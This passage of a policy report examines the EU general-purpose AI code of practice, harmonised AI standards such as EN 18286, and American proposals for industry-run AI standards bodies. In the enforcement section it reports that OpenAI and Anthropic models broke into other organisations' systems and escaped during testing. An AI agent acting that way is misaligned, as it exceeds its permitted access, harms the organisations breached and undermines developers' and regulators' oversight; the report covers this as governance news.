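| Subject | Earlier wording | Third draft | What Google and Microsoft argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers must assess | One of the "other types of risk for potential consideration" | It should be optional |
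| Datasets from third parties | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | The copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof |
| Copyright infringement by users | A prohibition on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts to mitigate the risks" of infringing output | The same objection |

The change on discrimination matters most for safety and security, because the list of systemic risks determines what a provider has to test for. The second draft had already separated compulsory risks from additional ones. The third draft moved discrimination into the additional category, so a provider had to check for it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 objected that this left providers to decide what was foreseeable.

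Google and Microsoft had asked for the move in identical words. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that they coordinated and "got their way". The shared wording is good evidence that they coordinated, or at least drew on a common source, but weaker evidence that they caused the change. Their papers went to governments, not to the chairs, who were also reading comments from hundreds of other organisations. The chairs could have decided on their own that discrimination depends mostly on how customers use a model, and other parts of the Act cover that use.

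Pressure came from the Commission and the American government as well as the companies. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had made competitiveness a priority, and in February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the code, although press reports of the letter date from late April, after the third draft. Separating these influences would require the chairs' working notes or the minutes of the provider workshops.

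In the final text, all signatories of the safety and security chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to this list. But signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so a company that found a serious risk of large-scale discrimination could not ignore it.

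External evaluation was also contentious. If only the developer tests a model, officials have to trust the developer's account of the results. An AI governance specialist at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation, although much less than the copyright measures. According to the news site Pulse Z, a group that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to those in charge of the code to ask for mandatory independent checks, more time to examine risky systems before release, and safety thresholds that a model must not cross.

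The final code includes the requirement Russell's group wanted, but with two exceptions. Developers must have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. A company can skip the external tests if it can show that the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it makes reasonable efforts to find suitable evaluators and fails. This second exception could matter a great deal, since few organisations can test a frontier model properly and those that can may be busy.

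The chairs finished the text in private and missed the May deadline. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), two critics of the process, alleged in a 30 June opinion piece, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access during this last phase. If they were right, those companies had access when the other participants had no further draft to comment on.

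The code still contains substantive requirements despite lobbying. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), while the code requires extensive misuse prevention and cybersecurity measures. They also warn that the discretion the rules leave to providers and the industry's role in setting standards could together weaken the limits on such agents.

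### Who signed

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. On 1 August it confirmed the code as an official way to comply with the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The AI Board, which represents the member states, also judged the code adequate. These approvals gave the work of thirteen outside experts its public standing, and the Commission could have withheld its approval.

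Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Anthropic also signed. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed only 21 full signatories. At least one small company on an earlier version of the list, Accexible, was no longer on it. The list included no large Chinese developers.

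Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It considered the code's other rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). It still has to meet the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright, but must find its own way to prove that it does.

Meta refused to sign the code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" months earlier, and later changes did not persuade it to sign. Its refusal suggests that the final code still contained commitments that at least one large developer did not want to make, but it does not show that those commitments were sufficient.

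The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that a member of the European Parliament complained about discrepancies between the code and the Act, and that the ombudsman asked the Commission for more clarity. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* says the inquiry concerns possible gaps between the two texts, including on how companies report energy consumption. This inquiry is separate from the campaigners' complaint about the consultants.

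### What a signature is worth

The main benefit of signing is a simpler relationship with the regulator. The European Commission told companies that it would focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, so a signatory knows in advance which documents and tests officials will ask about. A company that has not signed must demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means", so it must design its own method and persuade the AI Office that the method is good enough. Bertuzzi adds that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

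Signing the code does not give a company legal immunity. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out that the code provides no presumption of conformity, the legal benefit that comes with a harmonised standard. Under that presumption, officials must treat a company that follows the standard as compliant unless they can show otherwise. Without it, a company could in principle follow every measure in the code and still lose a dispute about what the Act requires.

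Companies also risked little by making the promise in the first year, because the duties applied from August 2025 but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A company could sign in 2025, get good publicity and put off the expensive parts, much as Glachant's model of unenforceable agreements would predict.

### Interpretation after publication

The July 2025 text still appeared to be in force in early December 2026, but officials and companies have continued to work out what it means. The signatories set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, so that everyone applies the code in a similar way. The taskforce gives the companies a permanent place in the discussion, which most other participants in the drafting do not have.

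So far the AI Office seems to have used these meetings to tighten the code. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. Officials said that a company's risk assessment should consider how people use a model after release as well as the results of earlier tests. They also said that companies may rely on the code's "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Marginal risk generally means the danger a model adds to what already exists, so a developer could use the clauses to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous rival.

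The European Commission also publishes longer guidance, such as *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), which covers the code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The code requires providers to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The study analyses the legal meaning of these terms, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into a checklist. If the AI Office adopts such readings when it investigates companies, they could matter as much as a change to the code's text.

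### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models, order corrective steps and impose fines. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers apply whether or not a provider signed the code, because they enforce the Act and not the code. When officials assess a signatory, they now check first whether it follows the code.

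The AI Office used its powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, some of the requests concerned security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. A company that cooperates early may therefore avoid some formal requests, whether or not it has signed the code.

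The code's first serious test involves OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed all of it. In July 2026 they disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Virkkunen later confirmed to the German news agency dpa, in *KI-Angriffe*, that the Commission had demanded information from both companies and several Chinese firms.

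*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also reports that three research and advocacy groups urged EU leaders, in an open letter that Russell again signed, to enforce both the Act and the code in full. The signatories argued that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Until it does, officials can more easily check whether a company's documents meet the code than whether those documents describe the model accurately.

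In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Any case would have to address the Act's research exemptions, because the models escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

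## How standards committees turn technical text into legal duties

Harmonised standards, unlike the code of practice, give companies that follow them a presumption of conformity with the parts of the AI Act the standards cover. Private standards organisations write the standards with experts from companies, campaign groups, universities and public authorities.

The standards cover "high-risk" AI systems, while the code covers general-purpose models. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. The high-risk rules therefore apply to a frontier AI developer mainly when it sells a system for such a use. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that AI agents do not automatically count as high-risk.

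The EU has used the New Approach to lawmaking since 1985. Under this approach, legislation states "essential requirements", such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and European standards supply the technical detail.

### From request to citation

The procedure begins when the European Commission asks one or more of three recognised organisations to write standards for a particular law, as the Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. In May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, the Commission sent a request to two of them, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart (CENELEC). Both are private bodies (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI standards process faces probe*, 2025). The Commission replaced the request in 2025 with one that matched the final Act.

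CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. These bodies appoint experts to the committee, collect comments on its drafts in their own countries and vote on the resulting text. Working groups within JTC 21 write the drafts and try to reach consensus.

EN 18286, called prEN 18286 as a draft, was the first standard to complete the procedure. It covers quality management systems, the written procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests, documents and monitors a product. Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system.

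| Stage | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission | May 2023, replaced in 2025 |
| Approval of the project | JTC 21 | October 2024 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | From 30 October 2025 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | European Commission | 14 October 2026 |
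| Article 17 starts to apply | Providers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

According to the timeline in Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, seventeen months passed between the request and the project's approval. The working group then took about a year to produce a draft for the public enquiry. At that stage, national bodies circulate the draft for comment and vote on it, according to the law firm CMS. In Germany, DIN (2026) took comments until 20 April and sold copies of the draft from €149.80. The formal vote closed in June, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for EN 18286, and Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to July.

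The Commission can influence a standard before the vote, but only indirectly. Seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They attend meetings and explain what the law means, but they do not vote or draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials also reviewed all existing drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and structure of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

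Once CEN and CENELEC have finished a standard, the Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Under the Commission's checklist, the text should agree with EU law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that other people can reproduce. Its requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits this last criterion awkwardly, because a quality management standard is largely about the company. The Commission can refuse a text but cannot rewrite it. It told the ombudsman that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the law and the proper procedure.

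A standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. EN 18286 had none until 14 October, although CEN-CENELEC had announced in July that it "changes everything". Since then, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports, providers that implement the standard have had a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The presumption extends only to the requirements that a standard covers. EN 18286 can help the maker of a hiring tool show that its procedures are adequate, but it does not establish that the tool is accurate.

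The standard is voluntary, but a provider that ignores it, like a developer that has not signed the code, must prove compliance in its own way, which costs more and may fail. The standard therefore works much like a legal duty, especially for a small company that cannot afford to prove compliance another way. If a cited standard turns out to be inadequate, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

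### How the delay changed the law

The first citation came almost three and a half years after the first request, and other standards are further behind. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that the cybersecurity standard was still a draft in mid-2026. The Act's main high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August of that year, so providers would have had to comply without the standards meant to set out how.

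Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" in place of missing or deficient standards. This power is the regulatory threat behind the committee's work, but the Commission told the ombudsman it was not planning to use it. It had urged CEN and CENELEC to speed up, might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

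The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to allow time for the standards, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, so the delay also increases the number of systems the Act may never cover.

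The episode shows that when a law depends on a private committee's text and the state does not want to write its own, the committee can postpone the law by being late. There is no sign that anyone on the committee stalled deliberately, and a company that had prepared for August 2026 may have disliked the uncertainty as much as campaigners did. Streeck and Schmitter's theory calls for a state that can replace a self-regulating system. The Commission had the legal power to do so, but writing the standards itself in time would have taken far more people than the dozen officials who reviewed the drafts.

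### Who sits on the committee

Outsiders cannot easily find out who writes the standards. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. A code of conduct forbids participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the minutes of Working Group 2, which was responsible for EN 18286. The Commission replied that it did not hold these documents. Five AI Office officials can log in to the committee's folders, but CEN and CENELEC own the documents there. EU rules on access to documents apply to what an institution holds, so officials' participation in a meeting does not give the public a right to its minutes.

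Corporate Europe Observatory says that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that Big Tech firms are overrepresented on JTC 21. To test this by counting members by employer, a researcher has to piece together affiliations from sources such as professional profiles. Even a complete list of employers would not show which clients are paying the consultants, so Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients.

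The committee's own figures suggest otherwise. In March 2025 its task group on inclusiveness sent the experts a questionnaire. According to the Commission, the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is useful but limited, because the results are on the closed platform, "independents" could include consultants who work for industry, and a headcount doesn't measure who drafts the clauses and who only listens. Both claims could also be true, because large technology firms could be overrepresented among the companies even if companies were a minority of the experts.

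The Commission considers a strong industry presence reasonable. Turning a legal requirement into a specification takes specialised knowledge, and companies are the main users of the result. But the same argument would justify giving companies a great deal of control over how much they have to do, unless other participants can challenge them.

European law recognises four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standardisation, and all four follow JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads Working Group 2, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and they contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The environmental coalition ECOS seems mostly to monitor the work.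 Other groups, such as the children's rights organisation 5Rights, also take part.

The four organisations are short of money and time. The EU gives them about €4.2 million a year in total, which has to cover every subject on which Europe writes standards. The Commission's evaluation found that they struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part, a lack of specialised skills and the way the standards organisations are run. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years and treat the expense as part of developing its product, but a consumer group that does the same has to take the expert away from another subject. The national bodies, not these four organisations, then vote on the finished draft.

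### Why technical choices are choices of value

The committee's balance matters more because some of its questions don't have purely technical answers. If two tests measure the same error and one gives more consistent results, engineers can settle which to use. But deciding how much error is acceptable also requires a judgment that isn't technical.

Suppose a hiring tool screens 10,000 qualified applicants, half of them women. One version wrongly rejects 5 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women, or 500 people. Another rejects 2 percent of the men and 6 percent of the women, or 400 people. The second version makes fewer mistakes, but three-quarters of them affect women. An engineer can measure these error rates and still not know which version a standard should allow. That depends on how much extra error is worth accepting for equal treatment, and an employer, a rejected applicant and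 a court might each answer differently.

A committee can avoid deciding how much risk is acceptable by requiring the provider to set its own level and write it down. The standard then looks neutral, but the provider makes the choice. An auditor who finds the required document has no basis for objecting to the level it sets. The Commission's objection to arbitrary choices is partly a defence against this, as was its attention to the level of detail in the early drafts.

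A standard's definition of quality can affect whom it protects. In ordinary quality management, a product is good if it satisfies the customer. The customer for a hiring tool is the employer, so a tool that quickly produced a short list of pleasant candidates might count as high quality regardless of how it treated everyone else. CMS notes that EN 18286 instead defines quality by compliance with the law and by the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Under this definition, the provider's procedures also have to consider people who never bought the product.

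Mueller and Yoo acknowledge the worry that standards disguise ethical questions as technical ones, but argue that a well-designed process can give people with different interests an organised way to negotiate what fairness or transparency should mean in a particular setting. This is a good argument for committees, but it holds only if the people affected are present and understand enough of the mathematics to object.

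### Two court rulings

The Court of Justice of the EU has twice ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued a supplier over stone that damaged a building, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court to interpret the European standard for such stone. The Court held that it could do so because a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, even though a private organisation wrote it. It based this partly on the Commission's role, which includes "detailed monitoring" of work on the standard and a check on the final draft. It also held that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the goods were fit for sale. By the same reasoning, a company that follows an AI standard may still lose a lawsuit from a customer.

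The second case followed from the first. Standards organisations hold copyright in their texts and sell them, so people may have to pay to read part of the law. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, and it refused. In March 2024 the Court ruled in their favour. The European Commission (2024) later summarised the judgment as finding an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

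The Commission reads this ruling narrowly, as requiring disclosure only once the Commission cites a standard. It argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not law, so it must refuse to release them if doing so would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On this reading, the public gained a right to see EN 18286 in October 2026, after the last opportunity to change it. The reading is legally coherent because a draft binds nobody, but the draft already contains most of the important choices, and outsiders see only its text during the public enquiry, not the arguments behind it.

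Corporate Europe Observatory took the opposite view in its complaint to the European Ombudsman, arguing that if standards are law, the principles of openness should also apply to the people who write them. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* lists the main concerns: the standards bodies need not disclose who works on the texts, they do not publish minutes, and the Commission allegedly failed to ensure a balance of interests. The ombudsman opened the inquiry in September 2025. She cannot overrule the Commission, but the title of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates that she sided with the complainant at least in part. That document appeared on 27 November, six weeks after the citation of EN 18286.

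### The international and American routes

Europe could have saved time by adopting an existing standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, have issued dozens of AI standards since 2017. One of these, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and sets requirements for an AI management system. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it meets them.

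The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the standard for Article 17. It found that the two texts differ fundamentally in the aim of the management system and in what they mean by "risk". A management standard generally helps an organisation pursue its own objectives, so the organisation may treat a danger to its reputation or profits as a risk. The AI Act addresses danger to other people. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has probably done some of the work for Article 17, but the certificate does not give it the presumption of conformity.

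The United States has relied on voluntary guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 after several rounds of public comment. It groups a company's work on AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It does not set an acceptable level of risk, and no federal agency fines a company for ignoring it. In 2024 NIST also formed a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups to help develop guidelines and tests. The consortium was placed under the institute that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

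In Europe, private organisations write the text and the state gives it legal force, whereas NIST is a public body whose text has no legal force of its own. Industry has a say in both, but companies have less reason to fight over NIST's text because they can ignore it.

Voluntary guidance can later acquire legal effects. Colorado's 2024 AI law offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. People who had commented on the framework as optional advice had in effect helped write part of the state's liability rules.

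### Do private standards work better than regulation?

Mueller and Yoo defend private standards as "second-best" because they expect traditional regulation to govern AI less well. Regulators have often chosen technical standards badly. In the 1990s, for example, the American government promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given the police access to encrypted communications. A researcher found serious flaws in it, few people used it, and the government abandoned it within a few years. If the law had required everyone to adopt the chip, its flaws would have spread with it.

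Private standards, by contrast, have to win users. Wi-Fi became the usual way of connecting devices to local networks because it was faster than Bluetooth and had a longer range, though many people had expected Bluetooth to win. Standards organisations also compete. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and other early developers of the Web founded the World Wide Web Consortium because they were frustrated by how slowly the Internet Engineering Task Force worked. Mueller and Yoo add that standards draw on the knowledge of people close to the technology, adapt quickly and cross borders easily.

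The examples mostly concern products whose users could tell when they worked badly. Someone with a slow connection notices and buys another device. A job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects may never know that the tool exists, and has no part in choosing the standard behind it. If developers and their customers choose between competing standards, they may well prefer the cheaper one, and competition will then favour lenient standards. Mueller and Yoo recognise the danger of such a race to the bottom, but consider it a manageable drawback of a voluntary system.

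Mueller and Yoo also concede that industry may capture the process. The people with the deepest technical knowledge often have interests that differ from the public's, and those best placed to speak for society often don't know enough to write a workable rule. Mueller and Yoo believe that careful institutional design and government support can control this problem, and that the benefits will then far outweigh the drawbacks.

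JTC 21's experience only partly bears on Mueller and Yoo's argument, because they recommend a different kind of standard. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard, a company that dislikes it cannot choose another and keep the presumption of conformity. JTC 21's slowness counts against the claim that standards are quick, although Mueller and Yoo could fairly reply that the standards' legal role caused much of the delay, since ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. But once a standard has legal force, the market can no longer correct a captured text, so other safeguards against capture become more important.

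Europe has some of these safeguards, including the official observers, the review before citation and the grants to consumer groups and small firms. The missing safeguard is public disclosure of the experts' employers and clients, which would take little work to add. CEN and CENELEC already have to report to the Commission every six months on how they have included small firms and civil society in the AI work. The Commission could ask them to include this information, then publish it.

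## American plans for an industry-run AI standards body

In the summer of 2026, several American developers wanted the federal government to oversee AI standards much as the European Commission does, though they disagreed about how much power the government should have. By late September, three of them were reportedly planning a standards body with no government role.

### The Forum, the public centre and the June order

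Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety research and common practices. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members. It publishes guidance on subjects such as testing, but members can ignore it. The Forum is therefore at the self-regulation end of the ladder, but it lacks the power over its members that Streeck and Schmitter expect of an association that governs.

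The nearest public counterpart to an industry-run standards body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI tests some models before release, but only when developers agree.

In May 2026 Politico published a draft executive order that would have given the government 90 days to review the most capable AI models. Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land, says President Trump was due to sign it that month but held back after objections from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. The order Trump eventually signed cut the review period to 30 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised it as an important step, according to Fortune (2026). Because officials wrote the order, industry's role counts only as consultation on the ladder.

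### Competing designs for a national body

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes building the American system around CAISI. Congress would make the centre permanent and fund it. CAISI would then develop safety standards, certify outside assessors and, once it had the staff and equipment, evaluate the most capable models before release. Developers would have to submit to this evaluation, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to disclose the findings and its response.

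CAISI would also have a deadline set by law. If it missed the deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from indefinite delays, but the safeguard would fail whenever Congress gave CAISI too little money to finish on time. A developer in a hurry would have no reason to lobby for a larger budget.

Under this plan a public agency would write the standards, while industry would advise CAISI on methods and its engineers could work there temporarily. Industry's role would be consultation, perhaps with some co-drafting. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

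Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (25 June 2026) would give industry much more of the work. It proposes a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), which industry would fund and a federal department would supervise. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board. FARO could pay market salaries, and its staff could hold security clearances. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. A frontier model would mean one trained with 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, until FARO or a federal agency found a better test based on what models can do.

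This is the American design closest to private interest government as Streeck and Schmitter defined it, because a company's activities determine whether it is a member and a public agency can veto the rules. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance, which engineers wrote as optional advice, could also become legally binding, since Google suggests that FARO could base its safety rules on it.

Google presents the idea as familiar and lists many precedents, including FINRA, the state bar associations, the American Medical Association and the body that oversees the reliability of the electricity grid. These organisations differ more than the list suggests. For instance, doctors are licensed by state medical boards, not the American Medical Association, and can practise without joining the association.

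At first, FARO's checks would cover only whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. Each developer would publish its framework, and an independent auditor would check compliance once a year. If a framework promised one test of whether a model could help with cyberattacks before each release, the auditor would confirm that the company had run the test but would have no standard for judging whether one was enough. The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would then go to FARO in confidence. Before each major release, the developer would also attest to FARO that it had followed its framework. Audits of the models themselves would begin once FARO had adopted technical standards.

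The plan is also unclear about whether the later audits would be mandatory. The full paper describes bodies that enforce binding rules and says that labs "could be required" to undergo the audits. In a short summary published the same day, Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits "voluntary". If developers could decline them, FARO would have far less to enforce.

Anthropic favored more state power than either rival did. It wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release. Under OpenAI's plan, by contrast, a developer could publish a bad test result, explain why it disagreed and release the model anyway.

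Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work, published his own proposal on 14 July. It called for a new body, modelled on FINRA, to review the most powerful systems for up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a legal requirement. The Straits Times quotes him as expecting most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need excellent engineers and a lot of computing power. Google's June paper starts with audits of procedure, whereas Hassabis would have started by testing the models. A voluntary start would let the body open sooner, but a careless developer could avoid review until Congress made it compulsory, which might never happen.

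Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind. He has said he will spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### How the supervised version stalled

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before 12 September, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On that date, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis.

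The Treasury reportedly backed one proposal that would have put the standards body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. The SEC has decades of experience overseeing private rule-makers but little experience testing AI models, so it would probably have needed CAISI or outside experts to assess proposed standards.

The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but it stalled. The explanations all rest on unnamed sources. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, links the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan, drawing on the same reporting, says the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Both could be right, since officials may have lost interest after the two executives objected.

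According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections and offered no alternative.

The 1985 theory holds that an industry organises itself because the state threatens to regulate. Here the federal government stepped back, and the companies kept organising. They may expect a later administration to be stricter, or want protection against free riders. The summer's break-ins by AI agents also gave them reason to worry about their reputation. These motives may be enough to found a standards body, but they are less likely to keep members in it when a standard delays a valuable product, because a company that leaves faces no federal rule.

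### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three companies' working group tentatively calls its project the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Nearly everything known about it, including the hope of launching by early 2027, comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for its 24 September report.

SAFA has four planned functions. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out what companies must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made, and decide which auditors are qualified. The last function could prove the most powerful, because whoever accredits the auditors influences how strict every audit is, including audits of SAFA's own founders.

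The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complicated tests and want evaluations beyond those it runs. A well-funded private tester could find dangers that CAISI would miss. It could also give Congress a reason to keep CAISI small, which would leave the government with no staff of its own to check the private results.

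Possible chief executives and chairs reportedly include Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Candidates for scientific adviser have included Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its list. Leaders from both parties would make it easier for a later government to recognise SAFA, but an adviser who sits on a founder's board would raise doubts about its independence.

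Membership is also unsettled. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The working group expects the first round to exclude Meta and many open-source developers, which publish their models for others to run and modify. SAFA's standards could still apply to them once their models became capable enough. They would avoid the early expense, but three competitors would have written any standard they later had to meet without them. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, had already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel".

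The table compares SAFA, as reported, with three of the summer's proposals.

| | OpenAI's plan for CAISI | Google's FARO | Hassabis's body | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | CAISI | FARO, with federal experts | The new body | SAFA |
| Who approves them | CAISI, under powers from Congress | A federal department, through its veto | A supervising agency, if it follows FINRA's model | No public body |
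| Who tests or audits | CAISI and assessors it certifies | Independent auditors | The new body | Outside testers, and possibly SAFA |
| Who pays | Taxpayers for CAISI, developers for yearly audits | Industry | Mostly industry | Presumably its founders |
| Who can block a release | Nobody | No explicit power | Nobody while review is voluntary | No powers announced |

Anthropic's proposed agency is the only one of the year's designs with a clear power to stop a release. The other plans differ mainly in who approves the standards. Google's FARO and SAFA would do much the same work, but a federal department could reject a weak FARO standard, whereas SAFA's founders would answer to nobody outside the industry. Stan adds that SAFA's enforcement powers are still undefined. A member that failed an audit might be expelled, have the failure made public, or face no penalty.

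李 also quotes a sceptic who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and thinks companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another organisation. The Forum is already three years old, so SAFA would have to do something the Forum cannot, such as making members submit to a test they would rather avoid.

### The White House accord

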